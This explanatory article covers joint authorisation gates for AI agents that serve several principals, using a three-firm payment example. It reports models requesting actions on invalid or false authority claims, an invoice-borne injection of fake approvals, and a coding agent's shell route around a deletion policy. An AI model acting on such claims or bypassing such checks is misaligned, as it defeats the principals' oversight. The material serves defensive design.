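# Deciding whether an AI agent may act when several principals must jointly authorise it

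## What it takes for an agent's action to be allowed to run

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to send messages, change records, deploy software or pay invoices. Most agents act for one person or company, which decides what they may do. Some act for several parties who have agreed that none of them can authorise certain actions alone. Such an action needs *joint authority*, which exists only when several parties combine their grants or approvals. Before the action takes effect, software must check whether those grants and approvals are together sufficient. Many of the designs for doing this with AI agents are 2026 proposals by single authors or companies, though they draw on much older practice in banking, the military and computer security.

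### Three firms and one payment

Three firms, North, East and West, run a joint venture whose AI agent pays suppliers. North has delegated authority to the agent for payments of up to €100,000, and East for payments of up to €50,000. West has delegated authority for payments of up to €100,000, but only to suppliers on a list that West keeps. The venture agreement also requires any two of the three firms to authorise each payment.

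The firms are the agent's *principals*, the people or organisations on whose authority it acts. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, also counts agents and services as principals, while *Problem Statement* (Yossif, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, reserves the word for a natural person. A firm's *delegation* is the authority it has granted the agent in advance, and the delegation's *scope* is the set of actions it covers. East's scope includes a payment of €40,000 to any supplier but no payment of €60,000.

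Suppose the agent matches a pump manufacturer's invoice to a delivery and proposes paying €40,000 to a specific account for that invoice. This is a *proposed action*, a concrete operation with all its parameters that the agent has not yet carried out. North's treasurer reviews it and clicks yes. The record of that yes is an *approval*, which, unlike North's delegation, applies only to this payment. Zhou and Zhang define an approval as a confirmation that either permits a sensitive operation or expands the agent's grant. In the joint venture, an approval cannot expand the grant, so a firm's yes counts only if the firm's delegation already covers the payment.

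The *gate* is the component that decides whether the proposed payment may go to the bank. It blocks the payment if only North has approved it. The payment can go out if East also approves, or if West also approves and the pump manufacturer is on West's list. Larger sums, where the three limits differ, need a fuller account of how scopes combine.

### Four questions about the same payment

Whether a specific action may run now is a separate question from who is asking, what the asker may do in general, and whether the action is a good idea, though the four are easy to confuse.

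*Authentication* verifies who sent a request or an approval. The gate must confirm that the request came from the venture's agent. Likewise, a message reading "West approves" doesn't count until the gate has confirmed that West sent it.

*Standing permission* is what the agent may do in general, which here means the three delegations. Much existing software checks only this. In *Faramesh* (2026), a design from the company Faramesh Labs, Fatmi writes that identity management governs who may act, but not whether a specific instance of an action should execute. Yossif describes the gap as one of time, because a person authorises an agent at one moment and the agent acts later, when that person is absent. The agent's credentials then show that somebody authorised the agent, but not that this action, with this amount and this payee, falls within the limits that the person signed. In an example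 from *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a user with a $500 limit tells the agent to pay $100, and the limit does not entitle the agent to pay $499.

*Execution eligibility* is the gate's finding that this exact payment may run now, given the current delegations, approvals and policy. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes an agent that prepares a software deployment under a single approval, which the owner then revokes. A check confirms that the software is still the right version, and the service delivers it despite the revocation. The paper also examines 17 security advisories, since fixed, from three deployed products. In five, an approval remained in effect after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the agent did. The equivalent in the joint venture would be a treasurer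 approving a payment of €40,000 to one account and an agent sending it to another.

Two firms may both approve a payment that is unwise, for example because the invoice is forged or the price is twice what it should be. Fatmi deliberately leaves the correctness of intent outside the gate's job, arguing that judging it would make the gate non-deterministic, so the same action under the same policy and state could get different answers.

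In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether dishonest signers could get an action executed on a false claim. They built synthetic tasks in which an agent receives a claim, such as that a manager has approved an expense, and the claim is sometimes false. They supplied proofs of authorisation from varying numbers of dishonest signers, under rules that included two of three. No false claim led to an executed action when there were fewer dishonest signers than the rule required, but every false claim did when there were just enough. Only one model, Llama 4 Maverick, passed the study's entry checks for this part, so the result is poor evidence about how models behave. But the gate would have accepted a proof with enough dishonest signers from any model, because the signatures were valid and the gate could not check the facts independently.

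### Propose, decide, enforce

Engineers usually split a gate into two components. A *policy decision point* decides whether an action is allowed, and a *policy enforcement point*, which sits in the path to the bank, allows or blocks the action accordingly. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a final specification from the OpenID AuthZEN working group, standardises the messages between the two. The enforcement point sends a subject (the venture's agent), an action (pay, with €40,000 as a property), a resource (the supplier's account) and, optionally, context such as the time of day. The decision point returns true or false.

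The agent first proposes the payment for the pumps. The enforcement point holds the call and sends a request to the decision point, which checks the payment against the delegations, the recorded approvals and the two-firm rule. The enforcement point then releases or blocks the call according to the decision. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) recommends recording the proposal and the executed action separately, so that an auditor can distinguish what the model attempted from what the system did.

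*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) divides the work further. Agents propose actions, a policy engine decides whether to allow them, and another component issues the token each action needs to run. That component can withhold a token after the policy engine approves an action, but cannot issue one after a refusal. The rules are stored in a repository that the agents cannot write to, and two different people must sign any new policy, so a compromised agent cannot loosen the rules that apply to it.

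Joint authorisation works only if the agent cannot bypass it. Computer security has long used the term *reference monitor* for a component that cannot be bypassed. Such a monitor is small, tamperproof and invoked on every access. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) places reference monitors at several points in an agent's loop, including one before the action. In a simulated procurement task, there were no hard-rule violations when the monitors' tests were exact. Violations appeared when noise was added, and they increased with the enforcement error rate.

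There are two common ways to stop an agent from bypassing the gate. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, keep the credential for the protected system behind the gate, so the agent never holds it. They point out that hiding a tool from the agent's menu is not enough if the tool still answers calls. Fatmi has the tool refuse any call that lacks a signed permit for exactly that action. In Fatmi's tests on a single workstation, all 10,000 direct calls without a permit failed. Fatmi also reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation from the same tests, which by the paper's formula means that about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes this to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, but the two results are hard to reconcile. The median decision took about two milliseconds, so in the joint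 venture nearly all the delay would come from waiting for treasurers.

### Why the decision stays outside the model

Software that verifies and counts signed approvals is more reliable than an instruction telling the agent to pay only when two firms have approved. The instruction is simpler, but, as Millstone and colleagues argue, it leaves enforcement to the same fallible model that reads untrusted text. A supplier could write in an invoice that East and West have already approved the payment, and the model might act on it. That sentence would have no effect on the software, which counts only approvals with verified signatures.

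Zhu and colleagues measured how often models request actions that the rules don't allow. Across 48 tasks, they gave four models invalid proofs of authorisation for false claims. Nemotron 3 Super requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. The gate executed none of these requests, but that was guaranteed because its code rejects invalid proofs. The experiment's finding is how often the models made requests that the gate had to block.

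The other two models hardly needed a gate, since GPT-5.4 made the request in 0.8% of trials and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. But another of the group's experiments is evidence against relying on a good model instead of a gate. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when a claim came with authenticated delegated authority, and the increase was about the same whether the claim was true or false. The model responded to signs of authority but didn't get better at telling which claims deserved it.

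A language model can also misapply rules when nobody is attacking. In *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the same model reached 24.2% of the correct actions without an executable policy and all of them with it. This is a reason to run the policy as code rather than ask a model to apply it from prose, though the evidence comes from one system.

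Enforcement can reduce how much work agents finish. Millstone and colleagues compared prompted agents with and without their gate, on mock versions of the business applications Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a failure whenever protected data reached the agent, its answer contained an exact protected value, or a forbidden change went through. With the gate, the failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of tasks fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, although the share completed both usefully and safely rose. Much of the experiment concerned what agents could read, and it did not cover human approval that persists while a request waits, which is the feature closest to the joint venture's needs.

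*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* acknowledges that a deterministic gate will return a false verdict if the agent falsifies the context it sends. In the joint venture, the gate therefore can't treat the agent's report that East has agreed as an approval. Approvals must come to the gate from the firms themselves or carry signatures that it can verify.

### Older rules that require two people

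Requiring two people for one dangerous act is an old idea. Under the *two-person rule* for Minuteman nuclear missiles, two officers compare a launch order with a sealed code from a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of the locks. They then turn two keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both, and a crew in another control centre must do the same. Banks use a simpler version called *maker-checker*, in which one employee enters a transaction and another confirms it. Both are forms of *separation of duties*, which means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. The traditional example is a cheque that needs two signatures. In computer security the idea is called *separation of privilege*, which Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates with a launch-code drawer with separate padlocks.

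In the joint venture, the agent is the maker and the firms are the checkers, so the agent's own proposal never counts as one of the two approvals. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that where agents can approve one another, the separation shrinks to self-approval. A bank holds all the authority over its own payments and divides it among its staff, and its management can change the division. But in the venture, North, East and West each hold only their own part, and nobody above them can supply a missing one.

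### What an ordinary access token leaves out

Much of today's software handles delegated access through OAuth 2.0. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) illustrates it with an example in which one owner consents once to access by one application. A woman wants a printing service to print photos that she stores on another site. She logs in to a server that the photo site trusts and consents there, so she doesn't have to give the printing service her password. The server then issues the printing service an *access token*, a string that stands for a particular scope and duration of access. The photo site checks the token and gives the printing service the photos.

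If three firms replace the one owner, each could consent separately, and the agent would hold three tokens. A bank that honours any one of them would pay on a single firm's consent, because nothing in North's token shows that a second firm must also consent. The firms could instead issue one token from a shared account, but then the bank could not tell which firms had agreed. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) observes that OAuth, despite its name, delegates access and leaves the authorisation decision to the server that holds the resource. The bank, or a gate in front of it, could therefore apply the two-firm rule itself, but it would have to get the approvals from somewhere other than an ordinary token.

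Most criticism of OAuth for agents concerns gaps other than joint consent. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent, whereas agents often act long afterwards. One remedy is to send a prompt to the person's phone when the agent needs consent. If the venture did this with three treasurers, it would collect three consents but still have no component to count them. *Beyond OAuth* and Yossif both object that a scope names a kind of operation but not its details, so payments of €400 and €40,000 can fall under the same scope. Extensions such as Rich Authorization Requests, which Millstone and colleagues mention, can narrow that gap by carrying finer detail, but a token that specifies the exact payment can still record only one party's consent.

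The interface that Gazitt and colleagues specify also lets an enforcement point send several requests in one batch, such as one for each firm. It can then have all of them answered, stop at the first refusal, or stop at the first permission. Stopping at the first refusal requires all three firms to approve, while stopping at the first permission requires only one. Neither option implements a two-of-three rule, so either the enforcement point counts the answers, which moves part of the decision into the component that should only enforce it, or the policy behind the decision point does the counting. The interface's true-or-false answer also fits joint approval badly, because a payment that has North's approval and is waiting for East's gets the same "false" as a payment that nobody may ever make, unless an optional note explains the difference. Millstone and colleagues give their gate a separate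 outcome for such cases, *defer*, which holds the call and turns into a denial if no decision arrives in time.

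## How authority granted by several principals combines

A gate that counts approvals also needs a rule for combining the authority each principal has granted. North, East and West have each granted the payment agent different authority, and there are four basic ways to combine such grants into permission for one action.

An *all-of* rule requires every principal to authorise the action, an *any-of* rule requires only one, and a *threshold rule* requires at least k of the n principals, like the venture's two of three. All-of and any-of are threshold rules with k = n and k = 1. Principals can also each hold a different necessary part of the authority. If a hospital owns patient records and a university holds the budget for analysing them, the analysis needs approval from both, and no number of approvals from university staff can replace the hospital's.

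### Which payments a rule makes possible

Let S₁ to Sₙ be the scopes that n principals have delegated. Under a k-of-n rule, an action is possible only if it lies in at least k of them:

Open(k) = { a : a lies in at least k of S₁, …, Sₙ }

At k = 1 this set is the union of the scopes, which contains every action that at least one principal covers. At k = n it is the intersection, which contains only the actions that all of them cover. Raising k can shrink the set but never enlarge it. With N, E and W for the three firms' scopes, the venture's rule gives

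Open(2) = (N ∩ E) ∪ (N ∩ W) ∪ (E ∩ W)

where ∩ means "in both" and ∪ means "in either".

A payment in this set still needs approvals. It can run only if at least two firms have approved it and the delegations of those same firms cover it. The possible combinations depend on the amount and the supplier:

| Proposed payment | Delegations that cover it | Approvals that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| €40,000, supplier on West's list | North, East, West | any two firms |
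| €40,000, supplier not on the list | North, East | North and East |
| €80,000, supplier on West's list | North, West | North and West |
| €80,000, supplier not on the list | North | none |

The right-hand column lists the *minimal sufficient sets*, which are groups of principals whose approvals are enough, but only if every member approves. The €80,000 payment to an unlisted supplier has no such set. Even if all three treasurers approved it, the gate would block the payment because it falls outside the delegations of East and West. One of those two would first have to widen its delegation.

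When scopes differ only in a money limit, the largest payment that can be authorised is the kth-highest limit. For a listed supplier, the limits are €100,000, €100,000 and €50,000, so two firms can authorise up to €100,000. West's scope does not cover unlisted suppliers, so for those the second-highest limit is €50,000.

In the second row of the table, €40,000 goes to a supplier that West has never vetted. North and East can authorise this payment because West's list limits only what West has granted. If West wants a veto over unlisted suppliers, the venture agreement has to provide one. Besanson records this difference in SARC by having each constraint name the principals whose authority must be present for it to apply. If the list applies only when West's authority is in use, it doesn't affect a payment that North and East authorise, but if it is a hard constraint on every payment, it blocks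 this one whoever approves.

### Whether limits add up

Suppose two firms have each delegated authority for payments of up to €50,000, and both approve a payment of €100,000. The formula rules out this payment because it falls outside both scopes.

Whether that is the right answer depends on what the firms meant by the limit. If €50,000 is the most that each firm will contribute to a purchase, adding the limits is reasonable, because the two shares cover the price. If it is the largest payment that each firm is willing to be party to, adding them makes no sense, because each firm would be party to a payment twice as large as it had accepted. A delegation for "payments up to €50,000" could mean either, so the gate needs an explicit rule.

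A contribution rule could allow a payment p if the approving firms divide it into shares, c₁ + … + cₘ = p, and each firm's share is within its own limit. The gate would then have to record the shares as well as the approvals. The agreement could also set a joint limit, for example €200,000 for any two firms, whatever each may authorise alone.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment protocol from the company ChainIT that puts such rules in one place. A versioned record for each organisation specifies who may act, within what limits and under what quorum. A grant to an agent carries one limit for each transaction and another for the total. The paper is the company's account of its own design and includes no evaluation, but the limit on the total is still useful because, with only a per-transaction limit, the agent could split an €80,000 invoice from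 an unlisted supplier into two payments of €40,000. North and East could then authorise both payments, even though no combination of approvals could have authorised the full €80,000.

When a firm limits the agent's total spending, what it authorises depends on how much the agent has already spent. Blackburn and colleagues note that two simultaneous requests can be checked against the same balance and both pass, so their protocol reserves the amount before it issues permission to pay. Three firms would also have to agree whether a payment approved by two of them counts against only those two firms' limits or all three.

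### Authority that belongs only to the pair

*A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) formalises joint authority in a logic of what principals state. "A says s" means that A makes the statement s, which can be a request such as "pay this invoice". "A controls s" means that the system trusts A on s, so if A says s, the system acts on it. "A ∧ B" represents A and B as cosigners, who jointly say s exactly when each of them has said it. Their approvals can arrive on different days, provided that both are about the same s.

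A system can trust A ∧ B on s while trusting neither A nor B alone, so individual limits don't automatically add up. If North controls one €50,000 payment and East controls another, the logic doesn't imply that they jointly control a €100,000 payment. Someone has to add the rule "(North ∧ East) controls the €100,000 payment".

The logic also has a relation, A ⇒ B, read as "A speaks for B". This means A is at least as powerful as B, so whatever A says, B says too. Abadi and colleagues use it for groups, where each member speaks for the group. This makes an any-of rule easy to write, because the system only has to trust the group.

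A rule requiring any two members of a group is harder to express, because A ∧ A is the same as A in this logic. A rule requiring "group ∧ group" therefore reduces to "group", and one member can satisfy it. A rule requiring "treasury ∧ legal" has a similar weakness, since a person who belongs to both departments can satisfy it alone. The paper proposes putting variables in the rule, so that it can require two different signers, x and y, who both belong to the group, but leaves this extension for further study. With only three firms, the venture can list the three pairs instead.

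### Chains of delegation

Joint authority differs from a *delegation chain*, in which authority passes from one holder to the next. For example, North might delegate authority to its treasury agent, which then delegates part of it to the venture's payment agent. All the authority still comes from North, even though two agents are involved. Each agent can pass on only the authority it has received, so the authority can narrow along the chain but never grow.

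Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, represents such a chain as a sequence of capability sets K₀, K₁, …, Kₙ. Each set must be a subset of the one before it. The last agent's effective authority is the intersection of all the sets, after the gate removes anything that has expired. In SARC, Besanson likewise defines authority at each further step as

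authₖ₊₁ = authₖ ∩ authority(pₖ₊₁)

where pₖ₊₁ is the next agent in the chain. Adding an agent therefore never increases authority, a property that Besanson calls *authority monotonicity*.

If each set lies inside the one before it, the intersection equals the last set, but it still matters because an earlier grant can expire first. Tallam gives lifetimes as durations, so a later grant can be no longer than its parent and still end after it. If North grants its treasury agent one hour at 9:00, and that agent passes on one hour to the payment agent at 9:50, the payment agent's grant lasts until 10:50. The intersection is empty from 10:00, when North's grant expires.

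Prohibitions combine in the opposite way from permissions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines a scope by its permitted resources R, action types A and data classifications D, plus a set X of action types that an agent may not combine. Two scopes along a chain combine as

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The permissions intersect and the prohibitions accumulate, so nobody further down the chain can remove a restriction.

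The term *composite principal* adds to the confusion, because Abadi and colleagues use it for both cosigners and delegates, while Tallam uses it only for chains. A gate that treated the three firms as a chain would intersect their scopes and block every payment above €50,000, including those that North and West may authorise together. The opposite mistake, treating a chain as an any-of group, is more dangerous because it would give the payment agent everything North had granted its treasury agent, however little the treasury agent had passed on.

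Many systems will contain both structures. The gate should then intersect the scopes along each firm's chain before counting how many firms authorise the action. Suppose West delegates through a procurement agent that passes on only €30,000 of West's €100,000 limit. West no longer counts towards a €40,000 payment, but North and East can still authorise it. If the gate counted first and then applied the procurement agent's limit to the result, it would wrongly block the payment. SARC combines the principals' authority first and then intersects the result with a single chain, which works when all the principals share that chain but not when each has its own.

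In the logic of Abadi and colleagues, "B for A" means B acting on A's behalf with proof of delegation, and the following equation holds:

agent for (North ∧ East) = (agent for North) ∧ (agent for East)

A gate can therefore verify two ordinary delegations separately, without needing a document signed by both firms. But combining cosigners with delegation chains can make the decision slow to compute. The general access problem takes exponential time, and the paper gives a practical algorithm only for rules of a restricted form.

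Agency law makes the same distinction. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American common-law rules, recognises two ways an agent can have several principals in one matter. A *subagent* is someone another agent appoints to do part of its work, and the appointing agent remains responsible to the original principal. An *agent for coprincipals* is someone two or more persons appoint to act for them in the same matter, as the three firms have done. An agent can be both at once, as the payment agent would be if West appointed it through a procurement agent. The Restatement defines an agent as a person, so software fits these categories only by analogy.

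### When each principal holds a different part

The counting formula fails for the hospital and the university. Suppose their agent proposes to rent computers for €5,000 and use them to analyse the patient records. Of the two, only the hospital can permit reading the records, and only the university can permit spending its money. Neither principal's scope contains the complete action, so the formula blocks it even when k = 1.

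The gate has to break the action down into the permissions it needs, R(a), and check that the principals' grants G₁ to Gₙ supply them all:

R(a) ⊆ G₁ ∪ … ∪ Gₙ

This test is looser than an any-of rule because it also allows actions that no single principal's grant covers. Some principal must still have granted each permission, but possibly none of them intended the combination. If the hospital lets the agent read records and the university lets it email outside partners, the agent can email the records to those partners. The prohibited combinations in *Bounded Agents* could prevent this if the gate accumulated them across principals as well as along a chain. It would be simpler to have both institutions approve the complete action.

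Besanson gives the example of a purchase that needs a requester's authorisation, a manager's approval and a budget release from finance, and combines the three by intersection. This works if each party's set contains the complete purchases it agrees to. If the sets instead contain what each party can do, they may have nothing in common. SARC aborts when an intersection is empty, so it would then block a purchase that all three parties support.

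### Extra participants and extra requirements

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a bank. In one, a case handler can pay compensation alone. In the other, the case handler can only request a payment and a reviewer can only approve it, so the two together form the only minimal sufficient set. The paper calls this change *authority separation*. If the bank instead hired a second case handler who could also pay alone, the result would be *authority replication*. Both changes give the bank two employees, but only authority separation requires both of them for a payment.

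This analysis was applied to 13 configurations of three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, to find which groups of participants could bring about each of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace. In Codex's two approval modes, 597 of the outcomes were possible, and 279 of those required both the assistant and a reviewer. In its Full Access mode, the assistant could bring about all 599 alone. Full Access therefore made only two more outcomes possible, but it let the assistant bring about the 279 without a reviewer.

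They also scored each participant's authority. For each outcome, a participant earns 1 if it can achieve the outcome alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant and 1/3 if it needs two. Its score is the average over all outcomes. In the mode where the user approves requests, the Codex assistant and the agents it could spawn all scored 0.764, so those agents duplicate the assistant's authority and don't act as a check on it.

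These results come from tools with one human user. A participant in *AuthorityLens* can also be a language model. In Gemini's Yolo mode with model review, almost every outcome needs two participants, but in nearly all cases both are models. A score of two therefore doesn't show that two organisations, or even two people, have agreed.

The distinction also matters when a venture grows. Suppose a fourth firm, South, joined with a €100,000 delegation and the rule became two of four. A payment would still need only two approvals, and more payments would be possible, because North and South could now authorise €80,000 to a supplier that isn't on West's list. Under an all-of rule, every payment would also need South's approval.

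### The default when nobody has chosen a rule

SARC has two rules for combining principals, all-of and any-of, and the system's designer must declare which applies to each class of action. All-of is the default. To use any-of, the designer must also specify who qualifies, as in a hospital where any senior clinician can authorise an emergency exception. If an agent concludes at runtime that an undeclared rule should apply, SARC escalates the matter instead of letting the agent decide. SARC has no k-of-n rule, so the venture's two-of-three rule has no direct equivalent.

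Besanson argues that an any-of rule adopted by default is unsafe because the system would act on incomplete authority. Shared assistants could easily end up with such a rule. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* that standard chat templates typically represent human input through a single "user" role. A model that receives messages from three treasurers through that role cannot reliably tell that two of them must agree, and may follow whoever wrote last.

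The objection to all-of is that it gives every principal a veto, as Besanson acknowledges. A firm could use its veto to extract concessions on an unrelated matter, or a treasurer could block a payment by being on holiday. If each of three treasurers answers before the deadline 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three answer in time only about 73% of the time.

All-of is still the better default for payments, since the firms can usually release a delayed payment but may never recover a mistaken one. The argument is weaker where delay does harm, as in the clinical emergency. For such cases the designer should declare a different rule in advance, because the default will otherwise block the action when it is urgently needed.

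American law on powers of attorney has the opposite default. A person can name more than one agent in a single power of attorney, and these are called *coagents*. If their power is *joint*, they must act together, and if it is *several*, each may act alone. The Utah Code's *Coagents and successor agents* (2024) lets each coagent act independently unless the document provides otherwise. According to the official comment in the Colorado Code (2021), this default makes it easier to deal with people who hesitate to accept a power of attorney from only one of the named agents, and it discourages people from signing separate, overlapping powers for different agents.

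That reasoning doesn't apply to the venture. Coagents use the authority of one person, who has already agreed that each of them may do so. North, East and West are three principals with one agent, and East's consent is no evidence that North agrees. The American Law Institute's rule on coprincipals allows them to appoint a common agent but contains no default for combining their instructions. Another section requires an agent to follow its principal's lawful instructions, but it can't follow both if North orders a payment and East forbids it. The venture agreement has to settle such conflicts in advance.

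### Approving the mandate or approving each payment

Principals can require a threshold of approvals when they create the agent's delegation, when the agent proposes an action, or both. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li list six types of delegation. One is *group delegation*, which is valid only if several principals authorise it, for example n out of m. Their framework stores delegations as links in a graph, and a trusted check confirms the n approvals before the system adds the link.

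The framework doesn't repeat that count for each action. It checks that the agent is working within the right scope and that a chain of delegations connects it to a user with permission for the resource. A chain from any one such user is enough, so the check on each action is closer to any-of. The underlying permission language has union, intersection and difference, but the paper doesn't claim that it has a general way to count.

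If two of the venture's firms approve a mandate for the agent to pay invoices of up to €5,000 each for 90 days, the agent could pay 400 invoices without contacting a treasurer. Applying the threshold to the mandate stops any single firm from giving the agent power over the venture's money, but it doesn't catch a duplicate invoice or a wrong account number within the mandate. Applying the threshold to each payment gives two firms a chance to notice such errors, but the 400 invoices would then need 800 approvals.

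In ChainIT's design, Blackburn and colleagues let an agent act without a human within the limits of a standing grant, and require a person's approval for anything beyond them, such as a new payee or a larger amount. The joint venture could do the same, requiring two firms to approve each exceptional payment and all three to approve any change to the mandate. Changing the mandate should need more approvals because anyone who can change it can raise the limits below which no firm reviews a payment.

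## Threshold rules: how many approvals, and from whom

Two firms must approve an exceptional payment, and all three must approve a change to the mandate. Both requirements are threshold rules. Suppose all three firms' delegations cover the action, so that whether the gate allows it depends only on who has approved it.

### Rules that another approval cannot break

Let S be the set of principals who have approved a proposed action. A threshold rule is a function f that returns yes or no for each possible S. It is *monotone*, which means that adding an approval never turns a yes into a no:

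if f(S) = yes and T contains S, then f(T) = yes

For the venture's payments, f(S) is yes when S has at least two members.

*The KeyNote Trust-Management System Version 2* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1999) describes a policy language that is monotonic, meaning that removing a credential can never make the authorisation decision more permissive. If a network failure loses an approval, it can therefore hold up a legitimate payment but can't cause an illegitimate one.

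The minimal sufficient sets describe a monotone rule completely, because f(S) is yes exactly when S contains at least one of them. For two of three, they are {North, East}, {North, West} and {East, West}. A k-of-n rule has n!/(k!(n−k)!) such sets, so three of five has 10 and four of seven has 35. Two monotone rules with the same minimal sufficient sets are the same rule, even if they are worded differently. For example, "North and one other firm, or East and West together" has the same three sets as two of three.

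The sets of parties who can together carry out an action may differ from those a system's settings suggest. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen and colleagues worked out these sets from what coding agents could actually bring about. In Codex's approval modes, a command policy intercepts forced deletions, but the assistant can start a permitted shell and send it the same deletion without the policy checking the command again. This reduces the minimal set for files inside the workspace from the assistant and a reviewer to the assistant alone. For files outside the workspace, a sandbox still stops the shell, so the reviewer remains necessary. OpenCode has no such sandbox, and a similar trick makes the user unnecessary even for outside files. In the joint venture, if the bank's website also accepts payments from a single treasurer, one firm is enough to make a payment, whatever rule the gate applies.

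### Weights and roles

A *weighted* rule gives each principal a number of votes and requires a minimum total. Suppose North owns 50% of the venture, East 49% and West 1%, and a payment needs approval from owners of more than half. The minimal sufficient sets are {North, East} and {North, West}, because East and West together hold exactly half, which is not enough. North therefore has a veto, and East and West have equal power over payments even though East's stake is 49 times West's.

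The *Shapley value*, a measure from cooperative game theory, shows this. It considers every order in which the principals could approve and gives each principal the share of orders in which its approval completes a sufficient set. Here North gets 2/3, and East and West get 1/6 each. The score in *AuthorityLens* would give all three firms 1/2, because each belongs to a minimal set of two. Chen and colleagues designed the score to measure what a participant can help bring about, and they note that a positive score doesn't mean a participant is indispensable. It is therefore the wrong measure for finding vetoes.

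A *role requirement* specifies what kinds of approver are needed, such as two people from finance and one from legal. With four eligible people in finance and two others in legal, there are 6 × 2 = 12 minimal sufficient sets, each with three people. As with the rule "treasury ∧ legal", someone who belongs to both departments may count towards both.

Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum note in *Delegation Logic* that their own policy language has the same weakness. They write that making two roles disjoint, such as accountant and manager, would need non-monotonic features, which the version they present lacks. It would need them because a new credential showing that an accountant is also a manager would cancel an approval that had previously counted. A gate can avoid the problem without disjoint roles by assigning each approver to only one place in the rule. Extra approvals can then help fill the places,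 and they never leave a filled place empty.

A policy can list approvers' roles without requiring an approval from each role. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a policy format with a required number of approvals and a roster of eligible people, each with a role. In its threshold mode, any eligible people can make up the required number. If the roster lists four people from finance and two from legal and the policy requires three approvals, three people from finance are enough without anyone from legal.

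The draft also has an ordered mode, in which approvers must approve in roster order. In this mode, "two of three" requires the first two people on the list, and the third is optional. The first two are the only minimal sufficient set, so the absence of either blocks the action.

Schrock tested the format with three verifiers, each written in a different programming language, on a shared set of cases that includes a valid two-of-three approval. Because the verifiers come from one team, Schrock treats their agreement as a consistency check and does not claim a proof for k-of-n rules in general.

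### Vetoes, refusals and silence

There are two ways to give West a veto over payments. The rule can require West's approval, or it can let West block a payment by refusing. The difference appears when West says nothing. The table assumes that North and East have both approved:

| West's response | Any two firms | Any two, including West | Any two, unless West refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | yes | yes | yes |
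| Does not answer | yes | no | yes |
| Refuses | yes | no | no |

Under the plain two-of-three rule, a refusal has the same effect as silence because the gate counts only approvals. If West's approval is also required, the only minimal sufficient sets are {North, West} and {East, West}, and the rule is still monotone.

The rule in the last column is not monotone in the messages the gate receives, because West's refusal can turn a yes into a no. The rule therefore gives no protection against lost messages. If West's refusal is lost, the gate pays. To prevent this, the gate would have to wait until a deadline and establish that no refusal was still in transit. Requiring a signed "no objection" from West is safer. This is really an approval under another name, so West's silence blocks the payment.

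Logicians would represent West's refusal with *classical negation*, which states that something is false, and West's silence with *negation as failure*, which treats something as false because nobody has shown it to be true. Li and colleagues plan to include both in the full Delegation Logic, along with priorities for resolving conflicts, but leave all three out of the monotone version. In the earlier *A Logic-based Knowledge Representation for Authorization with Delegation*, Li, Feigenbaum and Grosof named delegation, negation of authority and conflicts between authorities as central problems.

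Even when a refusal is not a veto, it can save time. Under a k-of-n rule, the gate can stop waiting after n − k + 1 refusals, because too few approvers remain to reach k. A two-of-three payment can therefore be rejected as soon as two approvers refuse, but if they don't respond, the gate has to wait until the deadline.

In Schrock's draft, a refusal is a signed record, and an authorisation that an approver has denied can never be approved later. But none of the ten checks in the draft's quorum gate covers refusals by other approvers, so North and East could still complete a two-of-three quorum after West refused. Whoever relies on the result decides how much weight to give the refusal. The venture agreement should therefore specify whether one refusal stops a payment, sends it back for discussion or is only recorded.

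The gate also rejects the whole set if any signature in it is invalid. Two valid approvals and a forged third would fail, even though the two alone would pass. This is cautious, but anyone who can add a record to the set could block a payment. The draft reduces this risk by checking each approval before it joins the set.

### Choosing k

A k-of-n rule allows an action when at least k of n approvers agree. Up to k − 1 corrupted approvers cannot force an action on their own, and up to n − k absent approvers cannot block one. These limits add up to n − 1, so raising k in a fixed group makes an action harder to force but easier to block. A two-of-three rule withstands one corrupted approver or one absent one, and a three-of-five rule withstands two of either.

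A corrupted approver can approve a bad action or block a good one by withholding approval. If a rule requires k approvals from n approvers, it needs k ≥ t + 1 so that t corrupted approvers cannot authorise an action on their own, and n − k ≥ t so that they cannot block one. The rule therefore needs at least 2t + 1 approvers.

Because an agent may propose conflicting actions, the threshold should also ensure that any two groups of approvers overlap. Suppose the venture has one spare pump and the agent proposes selling it to two different buyers. Two groups of k approvers have 2k places but only n people to fill them, so they share at least 2k − n members. If 2k exceeds n, at least one person must have approved both sales and could have noticed the conflict. Two of three meets this condition. If South joined and the rule became two of four, North and East could approve one sale while West and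 South approved the other. Requiring three of four would restore the overlap, with at least two firms in both groups.

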